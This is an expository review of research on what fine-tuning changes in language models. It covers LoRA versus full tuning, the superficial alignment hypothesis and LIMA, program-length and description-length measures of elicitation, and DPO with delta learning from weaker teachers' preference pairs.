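How much of an answer changes depends on how the developer tunes the model. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, repeated the token comparison on models they had trained in two ways. Full-parameter tuning can adjust every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original parameters fixed and learns small corrections to the network's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it can change a weight matrix in only a few directions, eight in these experiments.

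LoRA students stayed close to their base models, and adding training data barely changed the distance. Full-parameter students moved much further. Ghosh and colleagues then compared the first 5% of each sentence with the rest. In LoRA students, the KL divergence from the base model was high at the start of a sentence and then dropped sharply. These students had mainly learned how to begin a sentence, and the rest came from their pretrained knowledge. In full-parameter students, the divergence was higher throughout and fell less.

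The larger changes did not make the answers better. A LoRA student trained on 1,000 examples beat a full-parameter student trained on 326,000 in factuality and usefulness. On medical questions, a LoRA student trained on general instructions beat a full-parameter student trained on 52,000 medical examples. When full-parameter students stated falsehoods, the wording often came from training examples about similar subjects. They also wrote long, detailed answers like those in the training data, and sometimes continued after their knowledge ran out. LoRA students did not improve significantly with 52 or 326 times as much data.

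These results suggest that the small shifts in the first study may not generalize to all tuning. Full-parameter SFT can change far more than openers, and much of what it changes is content. However, Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate for full-parameter SFT and LoRA, and LoRA usually works best with a higher one. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore reflect how far each one moved the model.

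### Measuring the superficial part

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. At each position, a language model first computes a vector $h_t$ that represents the text so far. A final matrix $W$ then converts this vector into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues kept the base model's computation of $h_t$ unchanged and added a learned correction to the last step:

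$$\text{scores}_t=(W+\Delta W)\,h_t$$

The correction $\Delta W$ is trained to bring the base model's probabilities as close as possible to those of the tuned model, measured by KL divergence. Whatever it can reproduce counts as superficial, because the correction changes the choice of words but not how the network relates earlier tokens to one another.

For the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, the correction removed all the toxic and harmful answers in two safety tests, as full tuning did. It recovered about 78% of full tuning's improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, and 58% of its improvement on GSM8K's school word problems. The 7B base model solved 3.7% of the word problems, the corrected model 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%. The correction removed nearly all the difference between the base and tuned models in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, but some difference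 remained later in the answer.

Because this definition depends on where in the network a change can happen, it counts some useful habits as superficial. The corrected model learned to set out calculations step by step, which the base model often failed to do. That habit probably explains much of its higher score, and that part of the gain would be elicitation. Chen and colleagues also ran URIAL on the same problems, but it raised the 7B model only to 4.9%. The prompt nearly matched tuning in chat ratings but did far worse than tuning in arithmetic.

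*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the layers of base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, the internal representations stayed almost identical through most of the layers, with a similarity above 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no difference. The similarity dropped to about 0.94 in the final layer, which is closest to the choice of the next token. The parameters also changed most near the output.

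When Zhao and colleagues confined LoRA to the last fifth of the layers, the 1B model scored only 13.5% on GSM8K, compared with 19% when they tuned every layer. Tuning only a block in the middle worked best, and raised the 7B model's score from 28% to 37.5%. The best block varied with model size, and they had no rule for choosing it in advance, so the gain over ordinary LoRA may be somewhat inflated. The poor result from tuning only the last layers still suggests that the useful part of SFT lies in earlier layers than the largest changes, and that tuning does more than restyle the text.

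### What the shared prefix hides

The token comparison favors the base model, because at each step it is given the tuned model's text so far. By the time the Superman answer reached "comic book", the tuned model had already begun answering the question and had named both men. On its own, a base model might instead repeat the question or invent another one. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that the right opening can draw out knowledge the base model already has, and they report that "Thank you for asking! The" was enough to get the Chihuahua answer from it.

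That supports the claim that the knowledge was there, but it also means the small share of shifted tokens is a poor measure of how much tuning matters. A token that ranks fourth or lower can have a probability of at most 25%. At a rate of 7.8%, a 200-token answer contains about 16 such tokens, so the base model's chance of writing that exact answer is at most 0.25 to the power of 16, or about one in four billion. Any exact long text is improbable, and the base model might well write a different answer that is equally good. The calculation only shows that two models can almost never write the same text even if they agree on 92% of tokens, where agreement means that the tuned model's token is among the base model's top three.

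A single token can affect both a model's style and its method. In a word problem from Chen and colleagues, a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model began with a heading, added the three prices and gave a total of $203. The tuned model began with "To find", and the word "To" led it to work out each cost first and reach the correct total of $694.

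The other decisive token is a digit. The model with the superficial correction also wrote out the steps and got all three costs right, but it added them up to $894. Given the tuned model's correct working, the base model still gave 8 a higher probability than the 6 the tuned model wrote. The two models differed on 15 tokens in this answer, and most of the others were word substitutions such as "find" for "solve". A count of changed tokens gives the digit the same weight as each of these substitutions.

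### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of changing a few tokens. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained to reason through reinforcement learning, called SimpleRL and DAPO after their training recipes. The base model gave nearly the same probabilities as SimpleRL at more than 98% of positions, and as DAPO at more than 83%. In one experiment, the base model wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. In another, the trained model wrote the solutions and the base model chose the token at those positions.

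| Trained model | Who writes | Tokens swapped | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 3.9% (about 38) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 5.0% (about 29) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 7.8% (about 280) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 10.1% (about 173) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to produce or erase SimpleRL's entire gain. A human reader would often have considered the base model's substitutes interchangeable with the originals, yet many of them still made the solution go wrong. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the gain did not depend on a single word. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* reports a similar result.

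That 2026 paper compared several ways of choosing which tokens to swap. All of them could recover the trained model's accuracy, and the most efficient was to choose tokens by how much training had changed their log-probabilities.

These experiments show that changing a small share of tokens can greatly improve accuracy. They do not show that the base model could have made the same choices alone, since every replacement came from the trained model. This caution applies more strongly to *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), where an 8B reasoning model supplied about 8% of the tokens in a 0.6B base model's output. The combination recovered much of the larger model's performance and beat the 0.6B model's own reasoning version, but some of that ability surely came from the larger model, which was 13 times the size. The two models differed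 most on early tokens, and often on words that plan the solution. Those words made up 1.9% of all tokens but 14.1% of the tokens where the models differed most.

SFT on a teacher's text can change a model's word choices more than reinforcement learning, which does not train on such text. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics in both ways, using correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B for SFT. They then ranked the trained models' tokens under the base model, much as Lin and colleagues had done. The average token had moved by 0.98 places after reinforcement learning and by 10.6 after SFT on the teacher's short solutions, which had no long reasoning traces.

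In one word problem, 15 tokens changed rank after reinforcement learning and 390 after SFT. These are raw counts from answers of different lengths and include even small changes in rank, so they can't be compared with the 5% to 8% found in chat models. Meng and colleagues also found that SFT changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did, and that the changes extended throughout the response.

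Many of the words affected by SFT were still stylistic, such as "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and "maybe". They appeared even when the task was to write a resignation email. Which words stand out depends partly on the teacher. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examined the tokens that students still predicted poorly after SFT on long reasoning traces. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, these included "Perhaps", "probably" and "Another", which often introduce a new idea. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, they included "Thus", "indeed" and "yields", which continue the current line of reasoning.

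## One thousand examples: testing the claim that tuning is superficial

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* and trained a model of the same name to test it. They suggested that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that tuning then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, a base model can already write like a forum troll, a textbook or a helpful assistant, and tuning only selects the assistant's style. If tuning mostly teaches style, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

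### The LIMA experiment

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts with answers, totaling about 750,000 tokens. People rather than a teacher model wrote the answers, but the hypothesis also applies to a teacher's text, because if tuning can teach only style, it makes little difference who wrote the examples.

Four hundred of the answers came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts but a uniform style of answer, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and changed "This article" to "The following answer" at the start of wikiHow texts.

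They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on these examples, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning. The loss on held-out text got worse while the answers got better, so they chose the final version by hand using 50 spare prompts.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of five other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, the OpenAI model that Alpaca was trained to imitate. *MetaAI*, a critique posted on an internet forum in 2023, objects that these figures combine ties with wins. It lists wins and losses separately, so the ties can be calculated by subtraction.

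| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither clearly better | LIMA worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

GPT-4 won more than three times as often as it lost, which the 43% figure does not make clear. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative because it and LIMA started from the same base model. Alpaca 65B was trained on 52 times as many examples, but readers preferred LIMA's responses twice as often as Alpaca 65B's.

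Zhou and colleagues trained a 7B model on increasingly large sets of Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT rate the model's helpfulness. The ratings stayed about the same when the training set grew 16-fold, but rose by half a point on a six-point scale when the answers were filtered for quality and style.

The paper's best evidence for the hypothesis comes from conversation. None of the 1,000 examples had more than one turn, yet LIMA could keep up a coherent exchange for a while, though it failed at 15 of 42 turns. When the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained the base model again, the new version failed at 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so the ability very probably came from pretraining. However, the test covered only ten conversations, and the researchers graded the replies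 themselves.

### What the ratings left open

The crowd workers chose the answer they liked better, and nobody systematically checked whether the answers were right. The same weakness had made the copies of ChatGPT look so good. In one published conversation, LIMA writes an essay about watching the first moon landing. The essay mentions Neil Armstrong's first step, but a few lines later it describes Buzz Aldrin stepping onto the Moon with Armstrong following.

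The forum critique objects that *LIMA* contains no benchmark tests. One commenter replied that human judgement is generally better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into pretraining data and many benchmarks are badly designed. That is a reasonable defence if the question is which assistant people would rather use. But the claim that tuning adds no capability depends on what the model could do before and after tuning, and people's preferences between two finished answers are weak evidence of either.

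In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed that a judge can prefer the answers of a less accurate model. They tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 training problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The LIMA-tuned copy answered 14.7% of GSM8K's test questions correctly, and the GSM8K-tuned copy answered 46.5% correctly. GPT-4o then judged the same answers using LIMA's instructions for judges. It preferred the LIMA-tuned copy's answer in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K-tuned copy's in 0.24%.

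Answers in the GSM8K format are terse, consisting of short subquestions, each with its calculation, then a row of hash signs and a number. GPT-4o apparently preferred answers that read like a chat assistant's, even though it could have checked the arithmetic. The researchers repeated the comparison on SubQA, whose questions require two linked facts, such as which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. There, the copy trained on the task was more accurate (36% to 21%), and GPT-4o also preferred it (57% to 20%). Some of the accuracy gap on both tests may come from format, since only the task-trained copies had learned to answer in the expected form.

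### Scores that keep rising

If a few examples were enough, scores should level off early. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples, or as many as each dataset had. The tasks were school mathematics, two-step questions, programming and following instructions. Scores kept rising, roughly as a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

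Here $P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. The formula gives about 35% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500, so ten times as much data multiplies the score by 1.35. In programming, $b$ is 23.43 for the same model, and the same increase in data multiplies the score by only 1.10.

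The formula can hold only over a limited range, since it predicts that Llama-3 8B would score above 100% on GSM8K at around 280,000 examples. Larger sets also meant longer training. With the batch sizes the researchers used, the 8B model received about 150 parameter updates on 100 examples and about 1,400 on 7,500, so the extra examples may not account for all of the improvement. Scores rose in the same way on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems, which makes it unlikely that the model was simply recalling test questions.

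Pretraining still mattered a great deal. According to the fitted formula, Llama-2 7B reaches only about 21.5% on GSM8K after all 7,500 examples, well below what Llama-3 8B reaches after 100.

Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the mistakes to find out what was improving. They compared Llama-3 8B untuned with versions tuned on 100, 1,000 or all of the examples for a task. They had GPT-4o label every wrong answer each version gave on the test questions, using separate prompts for departures from the required format, wrong reasoning steps and, for mathematics, arithmetic errors. An answer could have several kinds of error.

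Training on 100 examples sharply reduced formatting errors, and adding more examples changed them little. Reasoning errors, and arithmetic errors in mathematics, fell further with 1,000 examples and again with the full set. Llama-3 70B showed the same pattern. The 100-example model's answers already had the right layout, so someone who only glanced at them might have thought the training was finished.

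The contrast between the curves is the most convincing evidence. The researchers also report that total mistakes track reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors, with $r^2$ values in mathematics of 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for formatting errors, and on SubQA of 0.99 and 0.83. These correlations add little because, with only four versions of the model, any two quantities that both decline will correlate strongly. GPT-4o was also told that the mathematical answers it was checking for reasoning errors were wrong, which may have made it more likely to find a faulty step.

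Fewer reasoning errors do not necessarily mean that a model has gained a new ability. Raghavendra and colleagues write that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". They sampled answers without worked examples in the prompt, so they measured what each version of the model does by default. The curve would look much the same if the base model could already solve the problems with a better prompt.

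They also tested whether tuning can add knowledge, using 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a question one step removed, such as who that artist's father is. They fine-tuned the base model on the direct questions, and did the same with a version already trained to do two-step reasoning on older facts.

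| Model | Direct, before | Direct, after | One step removed, before | One step removed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% | 65% | 12% | 37% |
| Trained on two-step questions first | 32% | 81% | 27% | 55% |

The models had trained on the direct questions, so their accuracy there shows little more than memorisation. The harder questions were new to them, and the improvement on those means that a model can learn a fact in fine-tuning and use it. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that earlier training in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. The evidence for this is weak, because on the harder questions the prepared model gained 28 points and the base model 25. Preparation made a clearer difference when the prompt included the event. Accuracy on the harder questions then rose from 27% to 71% for the prepared model and from 12% to 34% for the base model.

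### Measuring the claim in bits

These results refute the corollary if "enough" means that a small set of examples gets the best score a model can reach. The hypothesis itself is harder to test because it leaves "capabilities" undefined, which is why Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure program length instead. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, they look for the shortest program that does at least that well, and call its length the task's complexity:

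$$C(T_\delta)=\min_{P}\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\,\}$$

Suppose the task is to answer questions like "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?" with an accuracy $\delta$ of 90%. A program that starts from nothing has to contain enough English to parse the question and enough method to plan a solution, so even the shortest one is presumably very long. If the program can use a pretrained model's parameters $\theta$ without counting them towards its length, the shortest possible length is the conditional complexity, $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$. The difference between the two shortest lengths is the information the model holds about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks with high complexity have low conditional complexity given a pretrained model.

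The length of any program that reaches the target score is an upper bound on the shortest length, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues build several kinds. A program can contain a prompt, as in URIAL. It can also contain a few training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, or contain the trained parameters of an adapter such as LoRA. They count the script toward the length, but not the standard software libraries it calls.

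Prompts and examples are compressed with the model's own predictions. A token that the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, its cross-entropy loss in base 2, so text that the model predicts well adds very few bits.

The program that raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K is 4,358 bits long. If it works by prompting, as most of the best programs of that size do, its script takes up 3,704 bits, which leaves 654 bits, or 82 bytes, for the prompt. That is enough for about one sentence of plain text, or considerably more with compression. Even the smallest LoRA adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 131,072 bits, thirty times the length of the whole program.

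Other tasks gave similar results. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. A 151-kilobyte program brought Olmo3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. For comparison, Olmo3 7B's main pretraining stage used about 24 terabytes of text.

High scores can require much longer programs. The pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about $5\times10^{10}$ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B had gone through their developers' post-training, which included SFT, programs longer than about $10^4$ bits (1.25 kilobytes) made almost no difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and that post-training makes them easy to reach.

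The figure of 6.2 gigabytes is probably far above the true minimum. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each take up $4.8\times10^{10}$ bits, so the program almost certainly contains a complete new set of parameters. Those parameters came from fine-tuning on a dataset that compresses to about $3\times10^7$ bits, or under 4 megabytes, and a program that contained the dataset and repeated the same training run should produce the same model. Olmo3 7B reached its own best score with a program of only about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. Still, the shortest programs the researchers found for SmolLM3 fell well short of its best score.

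Vergara-Browne and colleagues also answer earlier critics. They accept Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that a few examples do not saturate performance, so their definition includes a target score. A model might need only a few hundred bytes to reach 72%, while the number it needs to reach 95% is unknown. They also tried the method of Chen and colleagues, who had counted as superficial whatever a change to the output layer could reproduce. On Olmo3 7B, changing only that layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate. They see no reason to count an ability as already present only if the output layer can bring it out.

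### Whether little information means no new capability

The claim that 1,000 good examples can turn a strong base model into a well-liked assistant has held up. The claim that fine-tuning on more than a small set of examples brings no further improvement on a task is false for mathematics and two-step questions. The version about program length holds for moderate scores on the tasks tested so far, but nobody can fully check it because nobody can measure how long a program would have to be without any model.

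People often read that last version as saying that tuning adds no capability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why a small amount of information can have such a large effect. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 possible rules for a task. An example that fits only one of them removes ten bits of uncertainty, even if its answer is just yes or no. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a base model might continue with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows which kind of reply to give, and the model can already do the arithmetic.

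To separate this from teaching, Donoway and colleagues measure how much of what a model learns from its training examples carries over to new ones. They call the quantity excess description length:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

In this formula, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the answers are random, the model may memorise all of them, but its expected EDL is zero because nothing it learned carries over to new examples. Donoway and colleagues advise counting only the tokens of the answer itself, since a model learns the format early and the resulting burst of information can look like a gain in capability.

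*Bits That Count* (2026) applied this measure to several model families and found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Sometimes a single example was enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counted trained parameters instead and found a similar result. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands.

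So when a tiny adaptation produces a large gain, elicitation is by far the most likely explanation. If the adaptation is a prompt, elicitation is nearly certain, because capability here means what a model can do under the best available prompting. It is less certain for changes to the parameters, since a small change might do something that no prompt can. Program length also excludes the training needed to find the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their adapters on the full training data, which for GSM8K meant an extended set of 395,000 examples, but counted only the resulting adapter. A short program may therefore describe an ability that took a lot of training to find. The same question arises for small sets of reasoning traces such as LIMO and s1.

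Learning a large amount of information doesn't reliably improve a model's capability either. The Qwen model that learned a million invented facts about places became worse at geography.

Post-training makes high scores easy to reach, but it may also raise the scores a model can reach. The best program found for the pretrained SmolLM3 scored 58.4% on GSM8K, and the best found after post-training scored 82.8%. Post-training may have added the ability behind this 24-point gain, or the pretrained model may already have had it and needed a program that nobody found. SmolLM3's developers used 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data, including questions based on GSM8K's training set. LIMA used only 750,000 tokens, which were much less closely aimed at the test. Lambert thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong, though partly right in its intuition, and expects it to hold up less well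 as developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning.

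## Preference tuning: what a model learns from a teacher's choices

LIMA learned by imitating answers, whereas in preference tuning the student learns from a teacher's choices between pairs of answers. Other models may have written those answers.

### Making the pairs

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of Tülu 3 made their preference pairs. They collected 271,000 prompts, had strong models (some with more than 70 billion parameters) answer them, and used GPT-4o to score the answers. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen answer and a lower-scoring one as the rejected answer. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

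Geng and colleagues tried a method that needs no judge. A small model writes all the chosen answers, and an even smaller model from the same family writes all the rejected ones. The method assumes that the larger model usually answers better. When GPT-4o judged pairs written by Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time.

A model judge's preferences can differ from people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers that differed in a single trait, and found that model judges favoured long and vague answers much more than people did. Reward models (models trained to score answers) came closer to human preferences on the use of lists and headings.

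### The DPO loss

The most common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). For one pair, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $P_\theta$ is the probability the student gives to a whole answer, and $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability the reference model gives it. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the student from before this stage. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the student near the reference model. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. The loss falls whenever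 the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?", the chosen answer is "Great question! It is 102" and the rejected answer is "It is 102". Before training, the student opens with "Great question!" 1% of the time and with "It" 50% of the time. Training changes these figures to 20% and 40% and doesn't change any later probabilities. The chosen answer is now 20 times as likely as before, and the rejected answer 0.8 times as likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from $\log 2$, or about 0.693, to $-\log\sigma(0.1\times\log 25)$, or about 0.545, even though the student is no better at multiplication.

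If the rejected answer were "It is 112", the student could also lower the loss by making 102 more likely than 112, which would be worth learning. But the opener would still give it another way to lower the loss, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. Length works the same way. If the chosen answer goes on to offer more help, the student can lower the loss by becoming less likely to stop after "102". *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes the general point that DPO can exploit any feature that happens to predict the winner in the training pairs, even one that played no part in the preference.

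### How strongly style responds

Geng and colleagues varied only the number of sections with bold headings. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per answer. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three sections and the rejected answer had two, it averaged 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. When the two-section answer was chosen instead, the average fell to 1.1. SFT on the three-section answers lowered it to 4.4. SFT pulls a student toward its examples, but DPO moves it in the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one, and in the first DPO run the student went far past both.

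Pairs from two fixed models contain many such differences. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well one feature predicts the winner. If the model behind the chosen answers uses the feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the other model in a share $p_r$, a guess based on that feature alone is right with probability

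$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected answers have headings, guessing whether an answer was chosen from its headings alone is right 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't make this shortcut less accurate.

In practice, Qwen3-4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs, with a median gap of 510 characters. In a dataset that drew on many models and a judge, the chosen answer was longer only 55% of the time. Answers from two OLMo 2 models hardly differed in length, so Curci and colleagues looked at formatting, such as bold type and hash marks, in answers to GSM8K's word problems. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers by formatting alone. It ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

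These shortcuts coincided with poor benchmark results. OLMo2-1B-SFT averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks. Training on the judged dataset raised this by 4.80 points, while training on data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Yet across the students in the study, DPO separated chosen from rejected answers more easily when training on single-pair data. The students were evidently learning something that predicted the winner but did not help on the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues did not retrain the students with the style differences removed, so their evidence that style was to blame is indirect.

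Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) did intervene on style in *Style-Debiased DPO*. They further pretrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles, which raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the articles from 41.24% to 56.21%. They then built preference pairs, with a reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. According to a judge model, about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO at its original settings lowered the probability of these answers too, and accuracy fell to 52.77% at best.

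The remedy was to reverse the preference in the pairs that differed only in style. In a set of 100 pairs, the 33 with a factual difference push the student toward the style of the reference answers. Reversing the other 67 and weighting each by 33/67 pushes it equally hard in the opposite direction, so the style signal cancels. Accuracy then rose to 59.17%, compared with 57.32% for a method that corrects only for length. Ordinary DPO at a lower learning rate left accuracy roughly unchanged, so some of the original damage came from too high a rate. This is also an unusually bad case for DPO, because most of the answers it penalised were right.

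### Win rates beside accuracy

Geng and colleagues tuned the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on several sets of preference pairs. In the table, the AlpacaEval 2 row shows how often a model judge preferred the student's answer, as a percentage corrected for length. The other rows show scores on tasks with checkable answers.

| Test | Before | GPT-4o-ranked pairs | Llama 3B over 1B | Qwen 3B over 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
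| AlpacaEval 2 (judged) | 12.2 | 32.8 | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.2 | 42.6 | 40.9 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 76.0 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 83.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 66.1 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 69.2 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 69.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.4 |

The judged win rate doubled or tripled. The student's scores rose a good deal in mathematics and by about three points on exam questions, but hardly changed in general reasoning and fell slightly in programming. The judged win rate therefore overstates how much the student improved, though unlike the 2023 copies of ChatGPT, this student became more accurate at some tasks.

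*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) found a less favourable trade-off. Its own preference-tuning method gave a 1B model a length-corrected win rate of 62% after one pass through the data, but slightly lowered the model's benchmark accuracy.

The choice of judge also affects length. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs, the student trained on those labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the student trained with the size rule. It also scored slightly lower on average over eleven benchmarks, at 62.9 against 63.4.

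### A stronger student from weaker teachers

The two right-hand columns of the table are the main evidence for what Geng and colleagues call delta learning. They propose that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if it could write a better answer than either. In an earlier test, they took an existing preference dataset and removed all answers from models near or above the level of Llama 3.2 3B. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

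They then made 21 datasets, one for each possible pair of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two datasets made the student worse. Both used chosen answers from the 72B model, with rejected answers from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. Geng and colleagues suspect that training lowered the probability of rejected answers that were better than any the student could write.

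A pair also transmits unintended differences. Qwen 3B is less resistant than Qwen 1.5B to attempts to elicit harmful answers, and training on this pair lowered the student's average resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the GPT-4o-ranked data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts may account for much of the decline.

Curci and colleagues report that the developers of Olmo 3, a later open model, used delta learning and found that its signal complemented that of judged data. Their own experiments, mostly on smaller or older students, were less favorable to delta learning. One difference between the studies is answer length. In the pairs of Geng and colleagues, the chosen answers were on average shorter than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777 for the best pair), so learning to prefer them would not easily make a student verbose. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs of Curci and colleagues,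 the chosen answers were much longer. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo pairs had no such gap and also did poorly.

Using more models to write the answers helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores instead of using a judge. Three of four students did better than with single pairs. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, gained an average of 2.00 points instead of 0.82, though judged data still gave much better results.

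### New capability or elicitation

The clearest case of a student surpassing its teachers is on GSM8K. Llama 3B scored 75.7%, just under the student's initial 76.0%, yet training on its preference pairs raised the student to 81.5%. The MATH result is less clear because Llama 3B (39.6%) and Qwen 3B (63.1%) both outscored the student (31.2%), so the student may have learned some mathematics directly from their pairs.

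Geng and colleagues read several of the Qwen pairs. In some, the 3B model was right and the 1.5B model was wrong. In others, the 3B model wrote out its working while the 1.5B model gave only an answer. Writing out the working can by itself raise a student's score on word problems, and such a gain would be elicitation.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B version. This raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it with the opposite preference instead lowered the score to 63.2. Because the preferred answers were the model's own, the small gain very probably came from eliciting abilities it already had.

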